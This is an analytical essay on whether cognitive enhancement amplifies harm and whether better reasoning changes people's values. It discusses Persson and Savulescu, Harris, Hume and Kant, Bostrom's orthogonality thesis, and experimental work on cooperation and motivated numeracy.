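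They then argue that killing a person would do more harm than saving her life would do good, even if the two were equally easy. A person stays alive only while countless conditions hold, such as having air, food and a working heart. Removing any one of them takes away all the good that her future would have contained. Someone who saves her life on one occasion supplies only one condition, and so can't claim credit for her whole future. They compare a life to a house of cards, which collapses when someone removes a single card but stands only if nearly all of them stay in place.

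Their own definition of a benefit counts against this. Suppose a girl with seventy good years ahead of her falls into a pond. A passer-by who pulls her out leaves her seventy years better off than she would have been without him. A murderer who held her under would leave her seventy years worse off. Her future depends on food and doctors in both cases, so the benefit is as large as the harm. The house of cards illustrates well why lives are easy to end, but that doesn't make saving one any less valuable.

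In *On the prospects of longtermism*, Persson and Savulescu (2024) reply to the philosopher William MacAskill, who is hopeful about the distant future partly because people sometimes do good for its own sake but rarely do harm for its own sake. They accept this difference in motives but argue that living bodies and ecosystems work only if many parts work together, so an unplanned change is more likely to damage them than to improve them. People who pursue small benefits for themselves and their families may therefore do great harm to strangers without wanting to.

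Elaborate crimes are also fragile. The ten-step fraud had only an 11% chance of success because missing any step would ruin it. A plot to build a weapon of mass destruction needs money, materials, skill and secrecy, and the police can stop it by removing any one of these. Simple means such as cars are the easiest way to do harm, but they kill dozens of people rather than millions.

This protection would weaken if science made the plots simpler. With a 0.8 chance of completing each step, a planner who needed three steps instead of ten would succeed 51% of the time without becoming more skillful. So the asymmetry is most worrying when combined with the claim that science is making mass killing easier, and much less worrying when the evidence for it is that a man can kill people with a car.

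### Ultimate Harm

A loss can also last without any further effort. Persson and Savulescu point out that keeping someone's life good takes food, shelter and medicine year after year, but once she is dead, nobody has to do anything to keep her dead. The largest such loss is what they call Ultimate Harm, which means making worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever. They think a superpower could do this with its nuclear weapons. The loss would be enormous, since worthwhile life might otherwise have continued for thousands of years. They say nobody could provide an equal benefit, because nobody can ensure that worthwhile life continues forever.

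Harris replies with the example of a doomsday machine. If a madman can destroy the world in an instant by switching it on, someone else can save the world just as quickly by killing him first. Persson and Savulescu agree that this would save the world that day, but they argue that the rescuer does less good than the madman would have done harm, because another madman might try the next day or an asteroid might strike. They add that Harris himself says there is "no such thing as *ensuring* safety".

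By their definition of a benefit, though, the rescuer does exactly as much good as the madman would have done harm, because without the rescuer the world would have ended and nothing worthwhile that happens afterward would have existed. The remaining part of their point is that protectors have to succeed every time, while a destroyer has to succeed only once. If someone made one serious attempt each year and the authorities had a 99% chance of stopping each one, the chance of getting through a century would be only about 37%.

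It also seems unfair to compare a certain loss with a guarantee of eternal life on Earth, because reducing the risk can be an enormous benefit without guaranteeing survival. If the chance of Ultimate Harm is a steady 1% a year, worthwhile life will last another hundred years on average. Halving the risk would raise the average to two hundred years, and few people in history could claim to have done more good than that.

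Ultimate Harm is also much harder to bring about than mass murder. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review of what could wipe out humanity, explains that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across the many environments where people live, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce. Humanity would also have to be unable to learn about the threat and respond well enough. Persson and Savulescu's second claim is only about harming millions of people. In 2011 they imagined a terrorist who attacked twenty of the world's largest cities, but billions of people would survive such an attack. They have since suggested that a catastrophe short of extinction might leave life barely worth living for the survivors. If that lasted, it would come close to Ultimate Harm, though they don't explain why recovery would be impossible.

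### Why harm must grow faster than good, or be impossible to undo

Persson and Savulescu need something as drastic as Ultimate Harm to show that enhancement is bad overall, and not just in one respect. In a hypothetical society of 1,000 people, 950 each do 1 unit of good a year and 50 each do 10 units of harm. Harm is ten times as easy as good here, in that each harmful person does ten times as much, but the society would still be better off by 450 units a year on balance. An enhancement that doubled everyone's effectiveness would raise this to 900.

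| | Good done | Harm done | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before enhancement | 950 | 500 | 450 |
| Good and harm both double | 1,900 | 1,000 | 900 |
| Good doubles, harm triples | 1,900 | 1,500 | 400 |
| Good doubles, harm quadruples | 1,900 | 2,000 | −100 |

If enhancement multiplies good and harm by the same number, it can't turn a good total into a bad one, no matter how much easier harm is than good. It would make things worse only in a society that already did more harm than good. If 100 of the 1,000 people were harmful, for example, doubling both would take the total from −100 to −200. So anyone who thinks enhancement would be bad for a society that does more good than harm needs a reason to expect harm to grow considerably faster than good.

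In 2008, Persson and Savulescu argued that scientific advances would add only a little to "our already high quality of life" and would slightly raise the risk that we die soon. According to Fenton, they compared this to a lottery with a 1% chance of losing everything and a 2% chance of gaining a small amount, which they thought it would be almost crazy to enter. They presented refusing to enter as a departure from standard decision theory. But at those odds, the lottery has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than half of what one could lose, so anyone who goes by expected value would also refuse to enter for a small prize.

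Fenton objects that the benefits of cognitive enhancement could be large. Many people live with disease, disability, failed crops or a changing climate, and science could improve their lives a great deal. She also cites Allen Buchanan's point that some enhancements have network effects, which means each person benefits more when others have them too. Clever researchers, for example, can achieve more when they can build on one another's work. If so, the good that people do may also grow faster than their capacity, and it isn't obvious whether it would grow faster than the harm.

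Irreversible harm changes the calculation in a different way, because it ends the series of good years. Suppose our society produces its 450 units every year and has a 0.1% chance each year of destroying itself. It will last 1,000 years on average and produce about 450,000 units. If enhancement doubles the yearly total to 900 but raises the yearly risk to 1%, the society will last 100 years on average and produce about 90,000 units. Each year is twice as good, but the expected total falls by 80%. With this kind of harm, enhancement is worthwhile only if it multiplies the yearly good by more than it multiplies the yearly risk. This is the strongest argument for the worry, and it holds even if most people are decent and every one of them becomes more useful.

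### One person in seven billion

In a debate with Harris in Belgrade in 2013, Savulescu said that it takes only one person out of seven billion to decide to use a biological weapon instead of shooting a hundred people with an automatic rifle. He added that some mistakes are now so catastrophic that nobody will be left to learn from them (Harris and Savulescu, 2015, *A Debate about Moral Enhancement*).

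Suppose n people are willing and able to attempt a catastrophe, and each has a probability p of succeeding in a given year. Each fails with probability 1 − p, so all of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose p is 0.001. If there are ten such people, the yearly risk is about 1%. If there are 1,000, it is about 63%, although none of them is more likely to succeed than before. Reducing p to 0.0001 for those 1,000 people lowers the risk to about 10%. These figures are invented, and the formula assumes that the attempts are independent.

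Science and cognitive enhancement could raise n by giving more of the willing people the ability to cause a catastrophe, and moral enhancement could lower it by reducing the number of able people who are willing. Vaccines and police work reduce p, and Harris expects enhanced scientists to be good at reducing it. Persson and Savulescu warn that someone could engineer a strain of smallpox that would kill most of humanity, and Harris answers that "cognitively enhanced science might create a vaccine in time". In the example, though, making every attacker ten times less likely to succeed still leaves a yearly risk of about 10%, or about 63% over ten years. Returning to the original 1% a year would take a hundredfold reduction in p.

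The same calculation applies to moral enhancement. If it changed the minds of 900 of the 1,000 would-be attackers, the remaining 100 would still pose a yearly risk of about 10%. Harris criticizes Persson and Savulescu for saying that moral enhancement must extend to everyone to eliminate the risk, when by their own account it could only reduce malevolence. He is right that it can't eliminate the risk, but reducing it from 63% to 10% would be a huge achievement, so that isn't a good reason to dismiss moral enhancement. A better reason for doubt is that the 100 people whose minds it didn't change might well be the most determined.

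The attempts probably wouldn't be independent. One vaccine might stop everyone who relied on the same disease. If all 1,000 people succeeded or failed together, the yearly risk would be only 0.1%, the same as for one person. But plotters can learn from one another's failures, and then p would rise over time.

There may also be fewer people willing to end the world than Savulescu's remark suggests. Persson and Savulescu now accept that people rarely or never do harm for its own sake. They think people might still use nuclear or biological weapons to gain power or wealth. But someone who wants to rule the world has a strong reason not to destroy it, though he might risk doing so. A murderer who expects to die has less to lose, but he may want to kill only certain people. So n is probably much smaller for Ultimate Harm than for mass murder, and p is smaller too.

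David DeGrazia, whom Specker and colleagues quote, agrees with Persson and Savulescu that a small number of people are increasingly able to do terrible harm. David Wasserman, another philosopher in their review, doubts that individual moral defects explain all the evils discussed in this debate and thinks defective institutions may matter too. Institutions affect both numbers in the formula, because more people are able to attack if a government guards its weapons badly, and each of them has a better chance of succeeding if it investigates plots badly.

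### Less violence and more powerful weapons

Ronald Bailey, a science journalist, argues in Oxford Martin School's *Too Smart for Our Own Good* that history is evidence against this worry. Greater intelligence doesn't seem to have made people more violent. Between the years 1000 and 2006, average income in Western countries rose nearly sixtyfold, which he treats as a rough measure of scientific and technological progress. Over a similar period, England's annual murder rate fell from 24 to 0.6 per 100,000 people. Americans gained about 22 IQ points between 1932 and 2002. International conflicts fell from about six a year in the 1950s to less than one a year in the first decade of this century.

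These figures are a good reply to Persson and Savulescu's claim that moral progress has been slow compared with scientific progress. A fortyfold fall in murder isn't slow, even if some of it came from better policing rather than better people. The figures are a weaker reply to the argument about catastrophe, because even a centuries-long fall in a national murder rate doesn't measure whether one person could now kill a million people.

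Persson and Savulescu agree that violence has declined. They cite Steven Pinker's estimate that if the wars of the twentieth century had killed people at the rate of a typical tribal society, two billion would have died instead of 100 million. But they think the growing power of weapons counteracts this, since one outbreak of violence could now end all life on Earth. That is possible, but it makes their view hard to test, because we would expect to see a peaceful century before a rare catastrophe as well as in a safe world.

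In the Belgrade debate, Harris and Savulescu discussed two laboratories that had altered a strain of bird flu so that it could spread more easily. The scientists wanted to prepare for the same change happening in nature, but both philosophers feared that terrorists might copy the work, as in the case of the conscientious biologist and the stranger. Savulescu also predicted that within a decade people would be able to make the most powerful biological weapons in a backyard laboratory. Nobody had carried out an attack with such a weapon by 2023, but somebody may have been able to.

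*Extinction of the human species* says further breakthroughs will probably make even more devastating weapons possible and allow people to use them more effectively. This partly supports Persson and Savulescu, but a more devastating weapon isn't necessarily one that a small group can build. Nuclear weapons are more than eighty years old, and only governments have them. For small groups, the important change would be a drop in the money, skill and material a weapon requires.

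In 2011, Persson and Savulescu predicted that perhaps millions of people would acquire the power to destroy life on Earth this century, and they listed artificial intelligence among the technologies that might give it to them. AI could make more people able to attack, without improving their minds, by supplying expertise they lack. It could also help defenders detect plots and develop treatments. If AI helps attackers more than defenders, the danger that Persson and Savulescu fear from cognitive enhancement may arise even if no one is cognitively enhanced.

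### Worse in one respect, or worse on the whole

In 2008, Persson and Savulescu concluded only that scientific progress is worse "in one respect". Harris took them to be betting against the overall usefulness of science and cognitive enhancement, and Fenton found it difficult not to read them as recommending slower scientific progress. Persson and Savulescu objected that they had explicitly left open the balance between good and bad. But their critics' readings had some basis, because the same article, as the Oxford Martin School column shows, also said that the growth of knowledge would be "instrumentally bad for us on the whole", which is hard to reconcile with leaving the balance open.

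Cognitive enhancement can increase the risk from malicious people and still reduce the total risk. Suppose, again with invented figures, that humanity faces a yearly extinction risk of 0.1% from malicious people and 0.9% from everything else, including new diseases, asteroids and climate change. Enhancement triples the risk from malice to 0.3%, but better science halves the rest to 0.45%. The risk from malice has risen, as Persson and Savulescu feared, but the total has fallen from 1% to 0.75%. If malice made up a larger share of the risk at the start, the same changes could raise the total.

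In a later paper, Persson and Savulescu go further. They speculate that technological development became worse, all things considered, about half a century ago, when it gave people the means to cause Ultimate Harm, and that it will remain so until we can handle those means in a morally responsible way.

The stronger claim is much harder to defend. Smallpox was eradicated after governments had built large nuclear arsenals, so on this view the risk of Ultimate Harm must outweigh that achievement and every other medical advance since then. It might, if the risk is high enough, because so much depends on the survival of life on Earth. The claim therefore depends on the size of the risk and on how much science reduces other risks, and Persson and Savulescu estimate neither.

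Even so, Persson and Savulescu don't want to pause cognitive enhancement, because they think scientists may need it to find ways of improving people's motives in time. By 2024 they had gone a little further, suggesting that cognitive enhancement may itself be necessary for safeguarding the future, since people who care about future generations still have to predict how their actions will affect those generations.

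## Whether thinking better changes what people value

Persson and Savulescu worry about people who become more capable but still want what they wanted before. Values also stay fixed in the formula p(c) × v, where a gain in capacity raises a person's chance of success, p(c), but doesn't change the value of her plan, v. But people reason about what to want as well as how to get it. If clearer thinking usually led them to better aims, cognitive enhancement would partly offset the danger it creates.

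### Harris on prejudice and false belief

Harris believes that moral enhancement must consist largely of cognitive enhancement, and his main example is prejudice. Douglas had suggested that weakening a strong aversion to certain racial groups would make a person morally better. Harris thinks such an aversion probably rests on false beliefs about the group, or on a failure to see what is wrong with generalizing recklessly from a few cases, rather than being a gut reaction like an aversion to spiders. People can discover that a belief is false, so he recommends education and rationality, perhaps with help from cognitive enhancers.

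Suppose a landlord turns away immigrants because he thinks they don't pay their rent. He then checks the records, sees that they pay as reliably as anyone else, and starts renting to them. He has given up his aim of keeping immigrants out, but he had that aim because he wanted to get his rent, which he still wants. Better reasoning can change a great deal of behavior in this way without changing what a person wants for its own sake.

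*The Greatest Vice?* applies a similar idea to atrocities. People who commit them usually offer reasons that would be respectable if the facts were different, such as protecting their families or removing a threat. Many Germans who took part in the Holocaust thought they were defending their country, but the Jews were not threatening Germany. Pol Pot, whose rule killed about a million Cambodians, told an interviewer twenty years later that his conscience was clear. The essay attributes much wrongdoing to ignorance and other cognitive defects that people don't notice in themselves, and comparatively little to a wish to do evil. If that is right, correcting factual mistakes could stop many harmful plans.

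However, a false belief can result from a prejudice as well as cause it. If the landlord already dislikes immigrants, he will be quick to believe bad things about them. If the rent records prove him wrong, he may start to worry about noise instead, and a sharper mind would help him find new objections like this.

Harris also points out that racism has declined dramatically over the last hundred years, and he credits education, public disapproval, the growth of knowledge and legislation. The decline is important evidence that people can change without drugs. But disapproval and legislation also restrain people whose reasoning hasn't improved. A landlord who fears a fine, for example, may rent to people he is still prejudiced against. Harris says the main problem is racist behavior, not racist belief, and that people should recognize their prejudices, be ashamed of them and above all not act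 on them. Overriding a prejudice in this way requires self-control and shame, and better reasoning may or may not produce the shame.

### Knowing what is good and being moved by it

Persson and Savulescu agree that education can reduce racism. But they argue that "xenophobic reactions" are part of human nature and can persist in people who know racism is mistaken. They cite research suggesting that people automatically register the race of everyone they meet, a by-product of mental machinery that evolved to detect alliances. Harris replies that everyone has this machinery but only a minority are virulently racist, so the machinery can't be very powerful.

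Persson and Savulescu are less confident that the minority is small. They suspect that professed anti-racism often hides xenophobia that can erupt when, for example, resources become scarce. They think this happened in Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia in the 1990s. These cases don't settle the argument, because propagandists in both places also spread lies about what the other side was planning. A person who kills a neighbor after hearing such a lie may be acting on an old hatred, a new false belief or both.

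Their other example is weakness of will. Harris concedes that we are "lamentably bad" at doing what we know we should, and Persson and Savulescu ask how cognitive enhancement could help people who already know what is right. On their view, a good person must also want to do right strongly enough to overpower selfish or xenophobic impulses. Hormonal treatment can reduce the risk that people who are sexually attracted to children will offend, and Persson and Savulescu add that no cognitive enhancement is as effective.

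These examples show that knowledge isn't enough, but they don't show the same of capacities in general, since self-control is a capacity too. More self-control might help someone who knows that racism is wrong and is ashamed of crossing the street to avoid a black stranger, just as it would help Schaefer's reluctant donor. The reply is stronger for people who know the relevant facts and don't care. The pension fraudster knows that his victims will lose their savings, so there may be no fact that would stop him and no better intention that self-control could help him act on.

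Harris says that ethical expertise means being better at knowing the good, not "being better at being good", and that people are entirely free to choose whether to act on what they know. On this view, an enhancer that improved people's knowledge of the good would still leave them free to ignore it. Harris welcomes that freedom because he thinks there is no virtue in doing what one must, but it also means he can't promise that people will use it well.

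### Carter and Gordon on wisdom

Persson and Savulescu treat cognitive and moral enhancement as separate projects, so that a government could discourage one and require the other. Carter and Gordon, in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, argue that anyone who properly understands either aim will find that it includes part of the other. The half of their argument that begins with cognitive enhancement has five steps:

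1. What makes an enhancement the kind it is, such as cognitive or moral, is its constitutive aim. A constitutive aim is part of what a thing is, in the way that aiming at truth is part of what makes an attitude a belief and not a hope.
2. Cognitive enhancement therefore aims at cognitive flourishing, whatever that turns out to involve.
3. Cognitive flourishing involves more than accumulating knowledge. It also requires wisdom, both practical (knowing how to live well) and theoretical (deep understanding of important matters).
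4. Wisdom is a moral good as well as a cognitive one.
5. So to aim at enhancing someone's cognition is partly to aim at a moral improvement.

Carter and Gordon support the third step with two imaginary people. Derek memorizes sports statistics until he has time for little else. He knows more facts than most people, but he lacks practical wisdom. His relationships suffer and he can't make sensible everyday decisions. Matilda knows a lot of science and mathematics, but she lacks theoretical wisdom. She gets a long list of good advice about how to live from a newspaper columnist and accepts all of it without asking why any of it is true. Carter and Gordon think both have defective cognitive lives.

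For the fourth step, Carter and Gordon argue that nobody can live well without knowing how to. They also report that nearly every writer on wisdom accepts an "anti-wickedness condition", according to which a person can't be both wise and wicked. Aristotle accepted something like it when he denied that a bad man could have practical wisdom. But Dennis Whitcomb, whom they cite for this consensus, doesn't accept the condition himself. Matilda is also an awkward example, because they say she has practical wisdom merely from believing the columnist. If practical wisdom is that easy to acquire, a wicked person could presumably memorize the same list and ignore it.

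A morally flourishing person feels sympathy, gratitude, guilt and anger when they are appropriate. Many philosophers think emotions involve judgments, and Martha Nussbaum thinks they are judgments, so that being angry with someone is judging that he has wronged you. If emotions are at least partly cognitive, then moral flourishing is partly cognitive too, and moral enhancement must involve cognition.

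This half depends on a broad use of "cognitive". Compassion may involve the judgment that a stranger's suffering matters, but that judgment is much closer to a value than to an ability like memory. A person could double the number of words she can remember, or plan a month further ahead, without becoming any more likely to make it. So even if Nussbaum is right, it follows only that moral enhancement would change some of people's judgments, not that sharper minds would make people compassionate.

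The argument from wisdom has a similar limit for narrow gains in focus or planning. If Derek took modafinil, he would probably learn more baseball statistics. Carter and Gordon could deny that this is cognitive enhancement, since it does nothing for his flourishing. But then most of the drugs now called cognitive enhancers might not qualify, and the danger that Persson and Savulescu describe would remain, because someone who can concentrate on building a weapon for twelve hours a day is more dangerous whether or not philosophers agree that she is enhanced.

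A university may sincerely aim at wisdom and still turn out clever cheats. Carter and Gordon don't deny this, and they call it obviously implausible that cognitive enhancement is sufficient for moral enhancement. They advise us to stop asking whether an enhancement is cognitive or moral and to ask instead which trait it would improve, what else it would do, whether it would lead people to treat one another better or worse, and whether it would increase the risk from destructive technology. These are good questions, and they could justify a course of study that cultivates judgment while counting against a pill that only lengthens the working day.

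### Hume's fruit and Kant's false promise

Carter and Gordon join a much older argument about whether we can work out by reason what to want. Mattey, in *Notes on Hume's Treatise*, traces the idea that reason should defeat passion back at least to Plato's *Republic*, and names the Stoics as its most prominent advocates. Hume argues in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, that we use reason to discover facts and find means, but that it can't move us to act without a desire, and that we use it in the service of desires we didn't reach by reasoning. He therefore thinks philosophers are mistaken when they talk, as they usually do, of a combat between reason and passion and call people virtuous only so far as they obey reason.

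Hume accepts that a desire can change when a belief behind it turns out to be false. In a passage that *Reason vs the Passions* quotes, he imagines wanting a piece of fruit because he expects it to be delicious, but "whenever you convince me of my mistake, my longing ceases". He also stops wanting to do something when he learns that it won't get him what he wants. Hume could therefore accept much of what Harris says about prejudice. The landlord's aversion should disappear when he sees the rent records if it depends on a false belief, as the longing for the fruit does. But it may persist if it is more like a fear of spiders, which many people feel even when they know the spider is harmless.

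But on Hume's view, someone makes no error of reasoning if he wants money, knows that fraud will bring it and has no stronger desire that the fraud would frustrate. Kant disagrees. In the *Groundwork*, he discusses a man who borrows money by promising to repay it, although he knows he can't. If everyone in need made such promises, nobody would believe them, so the man can't consistently will that everyone should do as he does. The pension fraudster is in the same position, because his fraud works only while people trust investment funds. On Kant's view, he is making an exception of himself that reason doesn't permit, whether or not he feels sympathy for anyone.

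Other rationalists have different accounts of what reason requires, but they agree that a person who reasons well will find some ends harder to keep. This doesn't mean a cognitive enhancer would make fraudsters honest, because a fraudster may never notice an excellent reason to stop, or may notice it and carry on. Kant knew this, since his cool villain is intelligent and is worse for it. A rationalist who wants to reassure us about enhancement also has to show that people who see such reasons more clearly tend to act on them, a psychological claim that Kant's argument about promises doesn't establish.

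Hume's view also allows a person's aims to change. Most people want many things, and those things often conflict. A fraudster who thinks carefully about the next ten years may realize that if he went to prison he would lose his daughter's respect, which he wants more than the money. He might then give up the fraud without acquiring any new desire. A Humean and a Kantian could investigate together how often enhancement would lead to such changes.

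### The orthogonality thesis

Work on artificial intelligence has produced a more general version of the claim that intelligence and aims are independent. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposes the orthogonality thesis, which states, with some caveats, that "more or less any level of intelligence" could go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent pursues for its own sake. A brilliant machine might be benevolent, or it might care only about collecting stamps.

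Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve a goal. This makes his thesis narrower than Hume's. A Kantian could agree that the stamp collector is possible but still say it isn't fully rational, because it never examines its goal.

A serious objection to the definition is that treating intelligence as only skill at pursuing goals leaves out the ability to assess them, so it is hardly surprising that any goal remains possible. If intelligence includes that ability, we can't assume that it varies independently of goals. The objection is especially strong for humans, because their abilities and desires depend on the same brain. If a treatment greatly increased a heroin addict's intelligence, we couldn't assume that his craving would stay the same.

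The objection shows why Bostrom's thesis can't settle what would happen to people who take enhancers, though it doesn't show that his stamp collector is impossible. The thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals can exist, while the strong form of the amplification claim is about what happens to one person as her capacities grow. Height and weight can be combined in many ways, but a child who grows taller almost always gets heavier. Similarly, brilliant villains can exist even if making a particular villain more brilliant would usually soften him, and we can only learn whether it would from evidence about real people.

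### Cooperation among abler players

Some of that evidence comes from games in which players choose between a quick gain and a longer partnership. For *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) recruited 792 people, mostly students, for a set of experiments with such games. In the experiments most relevant to capacities, participants took an intelligence test and came back on a later day to play for money. The researchers put higher and lower scorers into separate sessions without telling them why.

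The main game was a repeated prisoner's dilemma. If both players cooperated, each earned 48 points, and if both defected, each earned 25. A player who defected while the other cooperated earned 50 and left the other with 12. After every round there was a 75% chance of playing another with the same partner, or three more rounds on average. Defecting on a cooperative partner earned a player 2 extra points immediately. But if the partner never cooperated again, the defector would earn 23 fewer points in each later round, for an expected loss of 69.

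Higher and lower scorers began by cooperating at similar rates. By the end, the higher scorers were cooperating 80% to 90% of the time and the lower scorers about 40%. Much of the difference arose because lower scorers were more likely to defect just after both players had cooperated. Proto and colleagues compare this to "goal neglect", in which people can state a rule but fail to apply it. In a game where defecting brought no quick gain, the two groups cooperated about equally.

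The cleverer participants behaved better, but there is little sign that they had better values, so the result gives Harris little support. They seem to have wanted much the same thing as everyone else and to have been better at getting it. After the experiment, the researchers asked participants whether they had cooperated because it was the right thing to do or because it made them feel nice, and the groups' answers didn't differ significantly. When the chance of another round was only 50%, so that players could expect just one more, cooperation was low in both groups except in one unusual session. The higher scorers also punished defectors at least as readily as the lower scorers did.

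The experiment is probably a case of amplification with a good result. Cooperation was profitable, and abler players were better at sustaining it. In mixed sessions, higher and lower scorers earned similar amounts, which suggests that the abler players weren't exploiting their partners. Outside the laboratory, whether such cooperation is good depends on who else it affects. Two companies that quietly keep their prices high are playing a similar game at their customers' expense, and abler players would presumably be better at that too.

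A later experiment suggests that the benefit is also easily lost. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players about each other's intelligence, which reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. More intelligent players trusted their partners less when the partners had scored lower. In another game, where players wanted to coordinate but preferred slightly different outcomes, more intelligent players tried to force their preferred outcome. If enhancement were expensive and visible, it might create the same distrust between people who had it and people who didn't.

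### Numeracy and the gun-control table

Harris's argument depends on people applying better reasoning to the beliefs that support their prejudices. In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) found evidence that people use better reasoning selectively. They tested 1,111 American adults on numeracy (the ability and inclination to reason with numbers), then gave them a difficult table to interpret. For some people, the table reported whether a skin cream had made rashes better or worse. For others, it reported whether crime had risen or fallen in cities that banned carrying concealed handguns. The researchers randomly swapped the column headings, so the same numbers favored the cream or the ban for some people and counted against it for others.

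*Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* explains the problem with these figures:

| | Crime rose | Crime fell |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without gun control | 107 | 21 |

In the table, crime rose in 75% of the cities with gun control and in 84% of those without it, so the data favor gun control. A hasty reader sees that crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and only 107 without it, and concludes that gun control increases crime, overlooking that the table includes many more cities with gun control.

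Overall, 59% of participants gave the wrong answer. Among the most numerate tenth, 75% answered the skin cream question correctly, but only 57% answered the gun question correctly. In the model that Kahan and colleagues fitted to the results, people with low numeracy were 25 percentage points more likely to find the correct answer if it agreed with their politics than if it didn't. Among people with high numeracy, the gap was 45 points. The highly numerate apparently did worse on guns because they checked the figures carefully only when the obvious answer offended them, and otherwise accepted it.

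Kahan and colleagues think this can be a sensible way for an individual to behave. One citizen's opinion about guns has almost no effect on policy, but she may lose her friends' trust if her opinion is unpopular. If she cares about belonging, numeracy helps her keep believing what her friends believe. Numeracy would then amplify a value she already holds, which would make Harris's remedy weakest where he most needs it, since prejudices are often shared by a group.

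The result has not held up well. The difference between the two gaps was 20 points, with a margin of error of 16, so the true difference could have been quite small. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) lists one successful replication, in Australia, six failures and three mixed results. The failures include a study by Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, who asked 746 Western Europeans about immigration. Kahan and Peters had replied to critics that small or unrepresentative samples might explain such failures.

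Stagnaro and colleagues therefore used a nationally representative sample of 2,355 Americans, more than twice the original number, after one of the original researchers confirmed that it was representative enough. They kept the numbers in the table and tested five divisive topics, including gun control, immigration and taxes. People were 9 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics, so bias remained. But numeracy helped people just as much when the answer was unwelcome as when it was welcome. On gun control, the bias was 19 points among the less numerate and 2 points among the more numerate, although the difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant. Only taxation showed a pattern like the original one, and that wasn't significant either.

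Research with other methods and topics is mixed but leans the same way. McPhetres, Bago and Pennycook found that better reasoners were generally more inclined to accept scientific conclusions, with very little sign of motivated reasoning. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* reports no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans among 1,114 people who interpreted data about subjects such as masks and vaccines. In *Motivated reasoning about climate change*, more numerate people judged two invented studies more evenly, though the test of whether numeracy reduced bias toward their own side was inconclusive. However, *The polarizing impact of numeracy, economic literacy, and science literacy* finds that more knowledgeable people were more divided in their concern about immigration, while cautioning that motivated reasoning may not be the reason.

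On balance, this evidence favors Harris on questions of fact. Numerate people seem to read unwelcome data more accurately than other people do, though still with some bias. But none of these researchers improved anyone's numeracy, so we don't know whether a treatment that did so would have the same effect. People can also read a table correctly without changing their aims. For example, someone can accept that a gun ban reduces crime and still oppose it because he thinks people have a right to carry guns.

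### Which capacities are likely to change aims

The ability to weigh evidence has a better claim than any other capacity to improve people's aims, because so many aims depend on beliefs about the world. Someone who supports a harsh policy only because he thinks it saves lives has a reason to drop it if he learns that it doesn't. This kind of revision is compatible with both Hume and Kant, and the numeracy studies suggest that political loyalty doesn't usually prevent it.

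Reflection, meaning comparing one's aims with one another and asking whether one would accept the same treatment from others, might go further and change what a person wants for its own sake. Wisdom in Carter and Gordon's sense would include much of this reflection, and rationalists have most reason to expect good results from it. But neither the game experiments nor the numeracy studies tested it, and the results might not be good. The woman planning the eye charity, for example, might reflect on her life and decide that she owes strangers nothing.

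Better focus, planning, memory and self-control mainly amplify the values a person already holds, because they help her carry out a project without requiring her to ask whether it is worthwhile. They can also help her revise those values if she already wants to examine her life, since she needs concentration to follow an argument against herself and a good memory to notice that she is repeating an old excuse. Someone without that wish who is committing fraud can use the extra concentration to carry it out.

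Even when a treatment leads to revision, amplification may outweigh it. In the earlier example, treatment raised a fraudster's chance of success from about 11% to about 60%. If many such fraudsters take it and a fraction r of them reconsider and give up the plan, the share of the original group who succeed is (1 − r) × 0.60. This is lower than before only if r is more than about 82%. A weaker treatment would need less revision to offset it. If it raised the chance of completing each step from 0.8 to only 0.82, the chance of completing all ten would rise to about 14%, and 22% giving up would be enough.

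If fraudsters became better at thinking, the ones who gave up fraud would probably be the least dangerous. A man who joined in because he believed that insurance would repay the pensioners may stop when he works out that it won't. His partner never cared whether insurance would repay them, so working this out would give the partner no reason to stop.

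## Improving only the capacities that make moral judgment more reliable

Better planning helps people pursue any aim, including fraud, but better reasoning sometimes leads them to drop a bad one. Someone who wants to improve people without telling them what to value might therefore improve only the abilities they use to work out what is right, and not their planning. Schaefer has developed this idea in the most detail, first alone and then with Savulescu. He also favors strengthening people's wills.

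### Direct and indirect moral enhancement

Schaefer separates direct from indirect moral enhancement by the designer's purpose. A direct enhancement is designed to make people think or act as the designer believes they should, while an indirect one is designed to help them get morality right more often, whatever that turns out to require.

The same treatment could therefore be a direct or an indirect enhancement, depending on why it is chosen. Suppose an official who values altruism chooses a course in reasoning because it makes people more altruistic. That is direct enhancement, and she would presumably drop the course if it started making people less altruistic. If a colleague ran the same course because it taught people to reason well, that would be indirect enhancement.

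Indirect enhancement isn't completely neutral. In his doctoral thesis, *Moral Enhancement and Moral Disagreement*, Schaefer (2014) explains that he avoids calling it "procedural" partly because the designer must still believe that certain ways of thinking tend to produce good results. He claims only that they tend to.

He takes his reasons for preferring the indirect approach from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* and applies them to programs that would change a large part of a society, whether through compulsory drugs, subsidies or school lessons. One reason is that the designers may be wrong. Most policies leave people free to notice a mistake and object, but a program that gave nearly everyone the same moral outlook would leave few people to object. A government that had such a drug in 1850 might have made women content without the vote, and few women would then have demanded it.

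Another reason is that reasoning about moral questions is valuable in itself, and people do less of it when nobody disagrees. Schaefer doubts that staged debates, in which one side defends a view it doesn't hold, could replace real ones. He also values individuality, meaning that a person's beliefs and actions should be her own. For example, Alex is responsible if she punches Ben because she dislikes him, but much less responsible if Carlos makes her do it with a mind-control device. Schaefer thinks direct enhancement is too much like mind control, because it replaces the person's will with the enhancer's.

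Persson and Savulescu could answer that a society whose morality never improves is better than no society. Schaefer replies that people may need to correct their morality to survive some later catastrophe, though he grants that his reasons might not be decisive if humanity's survival required direct enhancement. His reasons count heavily against giving a whole society one detailed outlook, but much less against a narrow treatment. If a drug removed only the pleasure some people take in torture, it is hard to see what useful dissent society would lose.

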